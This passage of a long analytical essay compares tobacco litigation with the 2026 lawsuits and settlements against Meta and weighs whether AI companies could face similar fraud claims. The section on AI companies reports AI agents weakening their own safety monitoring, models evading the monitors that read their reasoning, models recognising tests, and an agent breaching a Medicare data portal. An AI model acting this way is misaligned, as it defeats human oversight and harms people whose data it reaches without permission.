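That judge, Gladys Kessler, was hearing the Justice Department's own suit against the industry, filed in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law aimed at organised crime. The department had to prove that the companies had worked together through a pattern of crimes, in this case mail and wire fraud. The nine-month trial had no jury, and the evidence included almost 14,000 exhibits.

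In August 2006 Kessler ruled that the companies had defrauded smokers for decades. She found that they had falsely denied that smoking and secondhand smoke cause disease, that nicotine is addictive, that they controlled nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted, and that they marketed to young people. They had promoted "light" cigarettes as less harmful although their own researchers knew that smokers made up for the missing nicotine by inhaling more deeply. They had also suppressed research and destroyed documents. She said their lawyers had "played an absolutely central role" in the scheme.

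Even a very damaging set of files may not support every accusation. Kessler found no proof of the government's allegation that the companies had deliberately held back less dangerous cigarettes.

Kessler's remedies were mild, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* explained. During the trial, an appeals court had decided that the racketeering law could only prevent future fraud, which ended the government's claim to $280 billion in past profits. Kessler banned terms such as "light" and ordered the companies to publish corrective statements. They appealed, and the corrections first appeared on television and in newspapers in November 2017 (*Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*), nearly 64 years after the Frank Statement.

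Kessler's ruling came eight years after the Master Settlement Agreement, so the states had used the documents to get a settlement while fraud was still only an allegation. A technology company may likewise settle before any court decides whether it hid anything.

### Facebook's research and the trials of 2026

Frances Haugen took thousands of pages of internal research and discussion with her when she left Facebook in 2021. In the most quoted finding, company researchers wrote on a slide that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that on eleven of the twelve problems in the survey, girls struggling with the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. The correction was fair, but Facebook published the slides only after the *Wall Street Journal*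 had reported on them.

Discovery then produced many more internal documents. The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026) quotes one exchange from a court filing, in which a Meta researcher wrote to a colleague that Instagram "is a drug" and that "we're basically pushers". The exchange resembles the tobacco memos in tone, but it is weak evidence of fraud by itself, because a researcher's alarm doesn't show what senior managers believed or that they told the public anything different.

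In a 2016 email, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that telling parents about teenagers' live videos would "probably ruin the product from the start". The email helps to prove a motive for keeping parents uninformed, but it isn't a false statement to them.

A pair of figures in the plaintiffs' filing fits the tobacco pattern better. According to the filing, Meta's researchers found that 3.1 percent of Facebook users had severe problems with their use of the platform and another 55 percent had mild ones. Zuckerberg allegedly pointed out that 3 percent of billions of people is still millions. The filing alleges that the company then published only the 3.1 percent figure, as an upper bound. If this is accurate, Meta published a true number and left out a much larger one, which is the sort of half-truth that the D.C. Circuit said could be fraud. But "mild" problematic use might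 include ordinary habits, so a jury would need to know how the researchers defined it.

Lawyers also challenged executives' own statements. In Los Angeles in February, they confronted Zuckerberg with records that they said undercut his testimony to Congress about whether Meta tried to maximise the time minors spent on its products (Dinzeo, 2026, *Zuckerberg confronted with Meta files on teen use in social-media trial*).

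The states made concealment central to the trial that opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Megan O'Neill, a deputy attorney general for California, told jurors that Meta had studied the weaknesses of children's brains and had titled one study "The young ones are the best ones". She also said that when Meta found a Facebook user was under 13, it disabled the account but left the child's linked Instagram account open. Another document described teenagers as "hooked", according to The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026).

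Arturo Béjar, the states' first witness, was an engineering director at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a contractor from 2019 to 2021 to work on safety. He testified that Meta, contrary to its public statements, was not using its safety research to improve its products. Engineers had good ideas for keeping material about eating disorders away from young users, he said, but after review each idea "got whittled down to a little pebble", as the Associated Press' *Trial for Meta begins with states arguing its platforms preyed on vulnerability* (2026) reported. Like Farone, Béjar could tell a court how his former employer had handled its researchers' findings.

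A week later the states questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. They showed the jury documents that they said proved Meta knew few teenagers were using its safety tools and that teenagers saw harmful content more often than adults. They also produced a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained that company lawyers were redacting important information about teen safety before it reached Mosseri, according to MLex (2026). The chat could help Meta, because Mosseri is less likely to have lied about information he never saw. It could also help the states, because he may look reckless about the truth if he spoke publicly on safety while lawyers filtered what he learned.

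Meta announced its settlement with 47 states the next day, eight days into a trial that the court had expected to last six weeks. The jury had not yet decided whether the states' account was right.

### Meta's reply

On its website, Meta objects to the use of "snippets of conversations or cherry-picked quotes". A YouTube spokesman made the same complaint about a slide on underage accounts. They have a point, because lawyers search huge numbers of messages for the worst ones, and employees joke, exaggerate and argue. The best answer is to let people read the rest, as they can in the tobacco archive. Some of the documents behind the accusations against Meta were still sealed when the plaintiffs' filing became public, which made both the accusations and Meta's complaint hard to check.

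Meta also argues that studying a problem is not the same as hiding it. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) describes more than a decade of listening to parents, researching the issues and making changes. Paul Schmidt, the company's lawyer in Oakland, told jurors that much of the case came down to government lawyers saying they would have made improvements a little differently. The argument about research deserves more weight than the one about quotations. If every internal study becomes an exhibit, a cautious company will commission fewer studies, and its users will be no safer. But research only helps Meta's defence if the company acted on it and described it honestly, and Béjar disputes both.

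Meta's researchers also knew less than the tobacco scientists did. According to Farone, scientists at Philip Morris widely accepted that cigarettes caused disease. Much of Meta's evidence came from asking users how they felt, which can reveal a serious problem without proving what caused it. So it is harder to show that Meta's executives knew their products were harmful, though a plaintiff may still be able to show that the executives misdescribed the research.

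Meta says it warned people. Before the Oakland trial, a spokesperson said the states had no proof that anyone was misled, according to OPB's *Meta heads to court in a landmark trial about kids and social* (2026). In New Mexico, Meta's lawyer Kevin Huff relied on the company's warnings about harmful content. "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone," he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026). The New Mexico jury still found against Meta. One verdict doesn't settle the law, but it suggests that a general warning may not excuse more specific reassurances.

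### AI companies that publish their own warnings

AI companies warn the public far more openly than cigarette makers or Meta did. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The large developers also publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, test results and known faults. In the card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026, OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

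By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had also published descriptions of 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to *Fortune*. On 20 October it described two agents that had weakened its safety monitoring, and it admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported. The tobacco equivalent would have been for the Frank Statement to announce that the companies' own scientists had linked cigarettes to cancer.

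The strongest reason to doubt that AI companies will repeat the tobacco story is that they may post what they know about a product's risks on their websites the day they release it. Plaintiffs' lawyers needed decades, smuggled documents and several state lawsuits to establish what cigarette makers knew.

Still, the companies decide what goes into these reports, and outsiders mostly can't tell what they left out.

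### What AI companies may have held back

In *We've been here before!* (2026), the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest argues that AI companies are knowingly misleading the public, much as cigarette makers did. She relies on the history of other industries and on technology firms' funding of academics, and offers no internal documents from AI companies. Her argument gives a reason to look for concealment, but it doesn't show that any took place.

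People suing OpenAI make a more specific accusation, that it misled the public about the safety of its products. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had also asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the condition after the report. The agreements resembled the confidentiality terms that had bound Wigand and DeNoble, and they make it harder to assume that the company has been fully open.

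OpenAI's handling of an incident in Australia raises the same doubt. In June 2026 one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Whether this was concealment depends on when OpenAI's staff understood what had happened. The company had poor monitoring if they found out in September, but if they knew in June, it withheld the details from those most entitled to them while telling the public in general terms that agents can misbehave.

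Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. This looks like the beginning of the tobacco pattern, in which people inside a company accept that something is dangerous, but the final step, a senior officer publicly denying it, appears to be missing. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back. A fraud claim would be much more plausible if either company released one of these models and called it safe while its own tests indicated otherwise.

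Investigators can look for such contradictions without waiting for a leak. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards.

### Whether candour helps in court

An honest warning weakens a fraud claim, at least on the subject it covers. Kessler imposed no injunction on Liggett, for example, partly because it had admitted that smoking was addictive and caused cancer, and had helped the government lawyers. But Liggett made specific admissions about its own product. A company that issues a frightening general warning and then falsely reassures people about a particular model could still face a claim under the half-truth rule. Every system card also gives a plaintiff more statements to compare with the company's internal files.

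The same warning can help a plaintiff who alleges recklessness. Outmezguine (2026), in *Is Tech Facing Its Big Tobacco Moment?*, argues that a company which keeps selling an unmodified product after learning that it causes harm has moved from negligence to "intentional recklessness", and he expects the theories used against social media to reach AI. As a statement of law this goes too far. Car makers know that people will die in their cars, and selling cars isn't reckless. American courts generally ask whether the defendant knew of a serious risk and failed to take a precaution that was cheap compared with the danger. (This differs from being reckless about the truth of a statement, which was the issue in the tobacco fraud case.)

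An AI company's own publications could save a plaintiff years of discovery on the first half of that test, because an executive who has publicly described how agents escape their controls can hardly testify that nobody foresaw it. The second half is still open to argument, and the same publications may help the company there because they also record tests, delays and safeguards. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days in September 2026 after one gained limited internet access, which is some evidence of care. A plaintiff would have to identify a precaution that the company knew about, could afford and did not take. Internal documents would matter again then, especially any showing that staff had proposed the precaution and managers had rejected it.

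Being candid also protects a company less when the person harmed never used its product, such as an Australian whose health records can be accessed through the Medicare portal.

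## Legal claims and the proof of harm

Damaging documents help plaintiffs only if their cases reach a jury, and for years most lawsuits over harm on social media failed before then because the companies could rely on Section 230 and on the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech. Cigarette makers' closest equivalent was preemption, which blocked some claims but not others. Plaintiffs have now got past the Section 230 and First Amendment defences by suing over how the companies built their products and what they told the public, and by keeping users' posts out of the argument as far as possible.

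### Getting round Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The outcome of most disputes depends on which duty the company is accused of breaching. For example, parents might sue Instagram for failing to remove posts that praise starvation after their daughter saw them and developed an eating disorder. Section 230 blocks that claim, however harmful the posts were, because deciding whether to remove posts is a publisher's job.

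A manufacturer has a separate duty to make a reasonably safe product. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a suit over a Snapchat filter that showed how fast the user was travelling. The plaintiffs said the filter, combined with the app's system of unexplained rewards, encouraged young people to drive dangerously. Snap had made the filter itself, and the filter would have been just as dangerous if nobody had ever posted a picture taken with it. In 2025 Nevada's supreme court applied similar reasoning to features that allegedly kept young people on TikTok for as long as possible.

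In their First Amendment defence, the companies compare choosing and ordering posts to a newspaper editor's choice of what to print, which is protected speech. The Supreme Court partly agreed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). But this argument can weaken their defence under Section 230. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a "Blackout Challenge" that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. A federal appeals court reasoned that if the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, they were not information provided by someone else, so Section 230 did not cover them. Other courts have disagreed, and a company that loses Section 230 protection on this ground can still argue that the First Amendment protects its recommendations.

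Suing over a company's own statements avoids most of these obstacles. A promise to parents that a platform is safe is the company's own speech, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. New Mexico sued Meta over both its design choices and its public assurances, and deliberately avoided suing it as a publisher, according to *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice, which won the case.

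### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff in Los Angeles, whom the court identified as K.G.M. and by her first name, Kaley, said that social media had hooked her in childhood and had made her existing psychological problems worse. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Defence lawyers objected throughout the five-week trial that questions were straying into content, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social* (2026). These features are hard to separate from content, because an endless feed holds people's attention only if it contains something they want to see.

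On 25 March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70 percent of the total, $4.2 million, to Meta. TikTok and Snap had already settled for undisclosed sums.

A Meta spokesperson said that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". That may be true, but Kaley did not have to prove that social media was the main cause of her problems. Under California law, it had to be a substantial factor, which must be more than trivial but need not be the only one. California also lets a plaintiff recover some damages even if she was mostly to blame, whereas the New Jersey rule left Rose Cipollone's family with nothing on their failure-to-warn claim.

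Both companies asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in June, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too. If the appeal court decides that infinite scroll is a way of presenting content and is therefore protected, thousands of similar suits will lose much of their legal basis.

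### New Mexico's child-safety case

Raúl Torrez, the attorney general of New Mexico, sued Meta in December 2023 for public nuisance and for violating the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer-protection law. The court tried the two claims separately in 2026.

The jury heard the consumer-protection claim first. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that jurors found Meta had made false or misleading statements and engaged in "unconscionable" practices that took unfair advantage of children's inexperience. To count the violations, the judge told jurors to work out how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or would not have used them if they had been. The state proposed counting all 207,800 monthly teenage users in New Mexico, which would have meant a penalty of more than $2 billion. According to Kiowa County Press,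 the jury settled on 37,500 users and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 per user on each of two counts, for a total of 75,000 violations and $375 million.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the nuisance claim in May without a jury. Mike Moore had planned a similar trial for the tobacco companies in Mississippi, but they settled first. Biedscheid ruled on 6 August, in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), that Meta had substantially contributed to a public nuisance.

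Biedscheid's reasoning depends on an analogy from Meta's own lawyers, who argued that a court can order a polluting factory to stop its emissions but can't demolish it or dictate what it makes. He agreed and applied the analogy to Meta. In his version, the platforms were the factory, posts and advertisements were its products, and the pollution was psychological harm to children and their sexual exploitation. He considered this harm a public problem, not just a collection of private injuries, because it spread beyond Meta's users to schools, hospitals and the police.

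Meta objected that other companies contributed too. Biedscheid agreed, noting that Snapchat is the main platform criminals use to blackmail children with intimate pictures, but he did not accept this as an excuse. He relied on a California case in which makers of lead paint were each held liable for a nuisance they had created together. But he reduced the amount Meta owed to account for the other companies' share.

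Meta's bill was $567 million, paid into a fund for five years of work, though the state's expert had proposed fifteen. Of the money, $420 million is for treatment, and most of the rest is for screening and prevention. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, likens the fund to paying for an environmental clean-up and distinguishes it from the jury's penalty for past conduct. The fund and the penalty total $942 million. Fortune (2026) compared that with Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion, a rate at which the company would earn it back in less than six days.

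The changes Biedscheid ordered to the platforms were more cautious than his findings. He accepted that autoplay, infinite scroll, notifications and visible counts of "likes" made it very hard for many adolescents to stop scrolling. Yet he left infinite scroll, autoplay and the recommendation algorithms alone, writing that restricting them might violate the First Amendment and Section 230 and would handicap Meta against competitors that were not part of the case. He instead restricted features less closely tied to content. Meta must stop most notifications to under-18s overnight and during school hours, hide like counts by default, and limit each under-18 user to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, or about three hours a day.

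The two halves of the judgment are in some tension. Biedscheid rejected the Section 230 defence because the state's claim concerned design, not users' posts. But in deciding the remedy, he said that several of the most important design features were closely tied to how posts are presented. The positions can be reconciled, because ordering a company to rebuild its feed interferes with speech more directly than ordering it to pay for clinics. Meta's lawyers will probably still quote his remarks on the remedy to challenge his ruling on Section 230.

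Meta said it would appeal, and Torrez expected the process to take "months, if not years", according to KANW (2026). The changes apply only in New Mexico, and PBS noted that Meta has no deadline for introducing them. The five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

### New Mexico's privacy case

Torrez's office had already sued Meta in 2021 over the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Cambridge Analytica was a British political consulting firm that obtained data from as many as 87 million Facebook users without their consent, through another developer's app. New Mexico accused the company of lying about who could see users' data and about how it handled hate speech and misinformation.

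On 25 September 2026 a jury found 26 of 29 statements by Facebook and its leaders misleading. The judge, Francis Mathew, found that Facebook had kept making promises after its own employees warned that it couldn't keep them. After the scandal, for example, it said it would tell users when apps misused their data. It told the users of two apps, out of thousands, according to *No corporation is too powerful* (Hendricks, 2026). Mathew called the company's investigation of app developers "willfully ineffective", according to *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* (Smalley, 2026).

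The penalty is so large almost entirely because of how the jury counted violations. For each misleading statement, it counted one violation for every person in New Mexico who could have been its audience, for a total of 43,899,725. That averages about 1.7 million people for each of the 26 statements, in a state with 2.1 million residents and 1.4 million active Facebook users. At $5,000 per violation, the total came to $219.5 billion. Mathew held that state law justified the full amount, then reduced it to $25 billion.

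| Figure | Total | Per violation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum under the statute | $219.5 billion | $5,000 |
| New Mexico's request | $35–40 billion | about $800–910 |
| Mathew's order | $25 billion | about $570 |
| Ceiling proposed by Meta | $3.45 billion | about $79 |

Interest at 15 percent a year adds about $10.3 million a day. Torrez thinks an appeal could take three or four years, which would add between $11 billion and $15 billion if the judgment were upheld in full.

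New Mexico's $25 billion penalty against Meta may well be reduced. Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, asked several law professors about the order. Peter Ormerod of Villanova University thought its weakest point was counting violations without proof that a particular person saw a statement or relied on it. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University suspected duplicate counting and asked how many times one company can dupe the same person. The jury counted about 21 violations for every resident of the state. Daryl Lim of Penn State Dickinson Law was less sure that the penalty would fall, because New Mexico's legislature had chosen to punish each wilful violation separately.

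The March child-safety verdict is useful to Meta because jurors applying the same statute counted only young users who had been misinformed in a way that affected their use of the platforms, whereas the September jurors counted everyone a statement might have reached. An appeals court could prefer the narrower method and still leave in place the finding that Facebook misled people.

Meta also argues that the penalty violates constitutional limits on excessive fines, and its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, called the case an attempt to "impose a tax on speech", according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for violating consumer protection* (2026). The speech argument is weak where the case concerns a false promise about data, but stronger where it concerns the statements on hate speech and misinformation, because those described how Facebook decided what to publish.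 Meta said in October that it would appeal. Mathew had not yet decided whether to appoint the independent monitor the state wanted.

### How strongly smoking is linked to lung cancer

None of these judgments shows that social media harms people in the way cigarettes do. That is a question for epidemiology, the study of disease in populations. Epidemiologists often answer it with a relative risk, which is the rate of a disease among people exposed to something divided by the rate among people who were not. A relative risk of 1 means the rates are the same, and 2 means the exposed group gets the disease twice as often.

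Richard Doll and colleagues measured the relative risk of death from lung cancer for smokers by following 34,439 male British doctors from 1951. After fifty years they reported, in *Mortality in relation to smoking* (2004), that lung cancer killed 0.17 of every 1,000 lifelong non-smokers a year and 2.49 of every 1,000 current smokers, a relative risk of about 15. The relative risk was about 25 for doctors who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day. The Surgeon General's 2014 report puts it at about 25 for both male and female American smokers.

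The size of the increase in risk is a large part of the proof that smoking causes cancer. Sceptics in the 1950s suggested that some hidden trait, perhaps genetic, led people both to smoke and to develop cancer. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues showed that if smokers had nine times the risk and smoking itself had no effect, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody has found a trait that comes close to this. The risk also rises with the number of cigarettes smoked, and smokers who quit have a lower risk than those who continue.

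A court can use a relative risk to estimate the chance that an exposure caused a particular person's disease. If smokers get lung cancer at 25 times the rate of nonsmokers, then of every 25 smokers with the disease, one would have had it anyway and 24 would not. The chance that smoking caused a given smoker's cancer is therefore about 96 percent. A plaintiff in a civil case has to show that causation is more likely than not, meaning a chance above 50 percent, and a relative risk above 2 meets that standard on statistics alone. The smokers who lost in court between the 1950s and the 1980s had evidence far beyond that threshold.

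### What studies of social media have found

The comparable numbers for social media are much smaller. In New Mexico's 2023 survey of high school students, those who used social media more than once an hour were 36 percent more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less (a relative risk of 1.36), and 25 percent more likely to have attempted suicide (1.25). Hardly any teenagers abstain completely, so the comparison is between heavier and lighter users, which probably makes the relative risks smaller than they would be in a comparison with non-users.

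Numbers this size could have other explanations. Loneliness could easily be a third more common among heavy users, and lonely teenagers may go online because they are unhappy. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether the unhappiness or the heavy use came first.

Kira Riehm and colleagues (2019) followed 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 and took account of earlier mental health problems. The US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory on social media drew on their study when it said that adolescents who spend more than three hours a day on social media face double the risk of poor mental health. The study is more persuasive than a single survey because it measured social media use before the mental health outcomes, but something else in a teenager's life might still cause both.

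Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used a better test for young adults in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). Facebook reached American colleges one at a time from 2004, so they could compare students at colleges that had just got it with students at colleges still waiting. Its arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 of a standard deviation (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a person and the average). This is good evidence that Facebook caused the change, because the order in which colleges got it had little to do with any one student's mood. But the evidence concerns a 2004 website without infinite scroll or recommended videos, and its users were older than most of the children in the lawsuits.

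In an experiment for *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of adult Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks, and their well-being improved by about 0.09 of a standard deviation. That would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people up three or four places.

### The dispute over small effects

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such results. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. They ran thousands of defensible analyses of the data instead of picking one. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. They noted that eating potatoes regularly was almost as strongly linked to well-being.

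Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied that the average hid the problem because it combined social media with television and girls with boys. When they reran the analysis in 2022 for girls and social media alone, they found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 with poor mental health. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation explained, so social media use explained about 1 to 4 percent of the variation in girls' mental health.

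The two sides also measure the link differently. Suppose that half of all teenagers are heavy users of social media, and that 27 percent of them are depressed, compared with 20 percent of the other half. (The figures are invented, but the ratio is close to New Mexico's.) Heavy use then explains only 0.7 percent of the variation in who is depressed. But out of every 47 depressed teenagers, 27 are heavy users, and seven of those would not be depressed if heavy users had the same rate as everyone else. If the link is causal, heavy use accounts for 15 percent of all cases. Because depression is common, even a small effect can reach many people.

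Researchers disagree about whether social media harms mental health. Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and found that cutting down on social media had no statistically reliable effect on mental health. Jonathan Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch objected that he had mixed trials lasting a day or a week, when people may be suffering something like withdrawal, with longer trials that tended to show an improvement. The objection is reasonable, though sorting studies after seeing their results makes it easier to find a pattern. Even a perfect experiment of this kind would miss part of the harm that Haidt alleges, because he thinks social media changed teenage social life as a whole, and a girl who quits alone still has friends who use it.

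Averages may also hide opposite effects. Ine Beyens and colleagues (2020) questioned 63 Dutch adolescents several times a day for a week and found that after browsing social media, 46 percent tended to feel better, 10 percent tended to feel worse, and the rest felt no different. The sample was tiny and the effects lasted hours, so the study is weak evidence about depression. But it suggests how a platform could badly harm a minority of its users while the average barely changes.

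A committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023) that existing research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, but accepted that it could hurt some of them. By the time smokers started winning lawsuits, no comparable body doubted the link between smoking and lung cancer. On the present evidence, social media likely does some harm to some adolescents, but the total amount is uncertain.

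### The same dispute in court

Biedscheid heard experts on both sides of this argument. Twenge testified for the state that social media contributed substantially to depression, anxiety and self-harm across the population, and that most studies following adolescents over time supported this. Meta's experts, including the psychologist Laurence Steinberg, testified that the research did not definitively establish a cause.

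The state's most precise figures came from Zachary Ward, a specialist in decision science and health. He analysed the New Mexico survey, adjusted for the other influences it recorded, and estimated what share of young people with each problem would not have it if they had not been exposed to social media. He put the share at 26 percent for symptoms of depression, 20 percent for symptoms of anxiety, and 40 percent for disordered eating among middle school pupils. He also estimated that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern because of social media, and that this group made up 21 percent of everyone with a concern. If both figures are right, about half of the age group had a concern, so the category must be broad.

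Ward used the same kind of calculation as the invented example above, and it has the same weakness. It can subtract only the effects of influences the survey asked about. Calling the remainder causal is therefore an assumption, although Ward also relied on his reading of stronger studies.

Biedscheid found Ward's analysis reasonable and thought Meta's experts had been too restrictive in what they would count as evidence. He also pointed out that three of them do not regularly treat patients. The criticism is odd, because it applies equally to Twenge, a research psychologist he found persuasive. He had better support from Kimothi Cain, a child psychiatrist whose clinic had begun screening its patients and found that social media played a significant role in the conditions of about 30 percent of them.

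The judge's conclusion is weaker than it may seem from the headlines alone. He had to decide the case on the available evidence, while a scientific committee can say that more research is needed. Under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, which he used as a guide, a cause need not be the only explanation for a harm, provided it is a significant link in the chain. He accepted that poverty, abuse and violence also damage the mental health of New Mexico's children, and held that Meta had to take the children as it found them. He also wrote that even without the percentages, he would have expected Meta's methods to cause more anxiety, depression and lost sleep.

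### Why consumer-protection claims need less proof

Ward's figures would not be enough for one teenager suing alone. If social media caused the symptoms of 26 percent of depressed adolescents, the chance that it caused the symptoms of any one of them is about one in four, well below the "more likely than not" standard. She would need evidence about her own life, such as medical records and a history of how she used the apps. Kaley's lawyers had to supply that evidence, and lawyers in the thousands of cases after hers will have to do the same for each plaintiff.

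A state suing over public nuisance does not have to identify which quarter of the depressed teenagers would otherwise have been well, because its claim concerns the whole population. Moore's team planned to use statistics on smokers' medical bills in the same way.

A consumer-protection claim requires even less proof of harm. New Mexico's statute covers statements that may, tend to or do deceive. The state had to show that Meta made such statements knowingly and, if it wanted penalties, that the violations were wilful. It did not have to prove that any child had been harmed. The March jury had to estimate how many young people would have behaved differently with better information, but its estimate of 37,500 could include teenagers who came to no harm. In the privacy case, Meta objected that the state had not shown that anyone saw the statements, relied on them or suffered as a result. Mathew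 still imposed $570 for each violation.

Laws like this are useful because, if the state had to wait for proven injuries, a company could freely mislead the public about any danger that takes years to appear, as the cigarette makers did. With a fixed penalty, the state can punish the lie without tracing its consequences. But the penalty then has no natural connection to the damage, which is why two juries in the same courthouse could produce maximum penalties of $375 million and $219.5 billion under the same statute.

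The 2026 verdicts give only limited support to the claim that social media is as harmful as smoking. The awards in these cases total about $25.9 billion, but 96 percent of that is the privacy penalty, which had nothing to do with anyone's mental health. The $375 million penalty was for misleading people about risks. It supports the claim that Meta behaved like the cigarette makers, but it is much weaker evidence of how large the risks were. Only the $567 million fund and Kaley's $6 million required a finding that Meta's products had damaged somebody's health. Meta's August settlement with multiple states added no such finding, because it ended their claims before the jury reached a verdict.

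Medical studies show that the harms of smoking and social media differ in kind as well as degree. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer, which is usually fatal and which few non-smokers ever get. Social media may add modestly to mental health problems that were already common among teenagers, up to 95 percent of whom use it. The total harm could still be very large, but it is much harder to prove in any one person. The plaintiffs best placed to win are therefore states that don't have to prove harm to particular individuals.

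## The 1998 tobacco settlement and the 2026 Meta settlement

The Master Settlement Agreement of 1998 and Meta's settlement of August 2026 both ended the states' cases before a court could decide them. New Jersey's attorney general, who helped lead the Meta litigation, called the 2026 deal the largest state consumer-protection settlement outside tobacco, according to Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas*.

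The two settlements differ in what they restrict. The cigarette makers accepted limits on how they advertised but could go on selling the same cigarettes. Meta has to change its product for users under 18, but the settlement leaves its advertising business largely unchanged.

| | 1998 tobacco settlement | 2026 Meta settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | The four largest cigarette makers; smaller ones joined later | Meta |
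| Governments | 46 states, the District of Columbia, five territories | 47 states, the District of Columbia, three territories |
| Money | About $206 billion over the first 25 years | About $12 billion guaranteed, up to $17.1 billion |
| Duration | Payments for as long as the companies sell cigarettes | Payments for ten years; main limits on teenage use for five, or longer if rivals accept similar ones |
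| What changes the amount | Cigarette sales, inflation, market share lost to non-signatories | Whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms |
| Conduct | Limits on marketing and lobbying | Time limits, night block, age checks |
| Enforcement | State courts | Courts, with an independent auditor |
| Claims released | States' claims over smoking, including those of cities and counties | States' consumer-protection and child-privacy claims |
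| Claims left open | Suits by individual smokers | Suits by individuals, school districts and local governments |
| Admission of wrongdoing | None | None |

### Payments tied to cigarette sales

Under the 1998 agreement, the four companies owed about $12.7 billion in initial payments by 2003, plus annual payments whose base amount began at $4.5 billion in 2000 and was due to reach $9 billion from 2018. An accounting firm raised each annual payment for inflation, by at least 3 percent a year, and then adjusted it for the number of cigarettes the companies had sold, so the agreement set no fixed total.

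The baseline was about 476 billion cigarettes, close to a year's US sales at the time. If the companies sold fewer, their payment fell by 98 percent of the percentage drop in sales, so a 10 percent drop cut the payment by 9.8 percent. The states got part of that reduction back if the companies' US profits had grown. Each company then paid according to its share of the year's sales.

The 1998 settlement worked much like a tax on every packet of cigarettes, except that no legislature had to pass it. It also gave the states a financial reason to want people to keep smoking. Meta's instalments are fixed sums that don't depend on how long teenagers spend on Instagram, so a state loses no settlement money if the new limits work.

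### What the cigarette makers gave up

The tobacco companies promised not to aim their marketing at young people or use cartoon characters. They gave up billboards, advertisements on buses and trains, branded clothing and paid appearances in films. Each could still sponsor one event or series a year under a brand name, but not a concert or a major team sport. They could also keep advertising in magazines and shops. The ban on cartoons did not cover human figures, so Philip Morris could keep using the Marlboro Man in print advertisements.

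The tobacco companies also agreed not to lobby against certain kinds of state laws meant to keep cigarettes from children. Meta, by contrast, intends to keep lobbying for a law that would make app stores verify users' ages, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

The agreement closed the Tobacco Institute and two bodies through which the industry had funded science, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research. The companies had announced the council, under an earlier name, in the Frank Statement of 1954. In their place the companies paid for a national foundation to discourage young people from smoking, first called the American Legacy Foundation and now Truth Initiative. The agreement barred the foundation from using the companies' money for personal attacks on them.

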